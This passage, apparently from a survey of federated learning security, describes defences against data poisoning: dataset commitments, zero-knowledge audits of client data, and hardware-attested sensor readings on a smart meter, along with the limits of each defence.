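Clients can commit to their datasets before the first round and prove in every later round that they used the same data. A data poisoner could not then adapt to the global model. This would rule out the attack in which Bouaziz and colleagues made new poisoned images at every step, and it would stop a poisoner from adjusting the size of its dataset to suit the server's defence. Guo and colleagues' signed records include a fingerprint of the data, so they could serve the same purpose, and with much less overhead.

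The server could also check properties of the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor request the result of any calculation on the dataset, with a proof that the result is correct. The server could use this to confirm that a client has at most 200 examples, or that every pixel value is valid, without seeing the images.

However, committing to the data doesn't make it harmless. Label flipping and backdoors with rare triggers don't require the attacker to adapt the data during training. A permanent commitment is also impractical for a keyboard app, whose users type new text every day, and it would do little against a phone that the server selects only once.

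### Proving where the data came from

When the data come from a sensor, protected hardware can also check where the training data came from. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a smart electricity meter that starts with an empty dataset, adds a reading only when the approved sensor program has produced it, and trains only on those readings. At each stage the meter's hardware signs a proof for the server. If an attacker takes over the meter's ordinary software and alters the training data or the update, the server can detect it.

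Each reading took about 0.7 seconds to collect and prove, or 82 seconds for the 120 hourly readings in the test. Training took under four seconds, but the network had only one layer of eight neurons. Running everything inside the protected area would have taken about as long.

This works because the approved program can read the meter directly. No such program exists for labels like "dog" or "pneumonia", which depend on a person's judgement. Even with the approved program, a householder can still try to mislead the electricity company's model by running the oven at three in the morning, since the meter will correctly record the electricity used.
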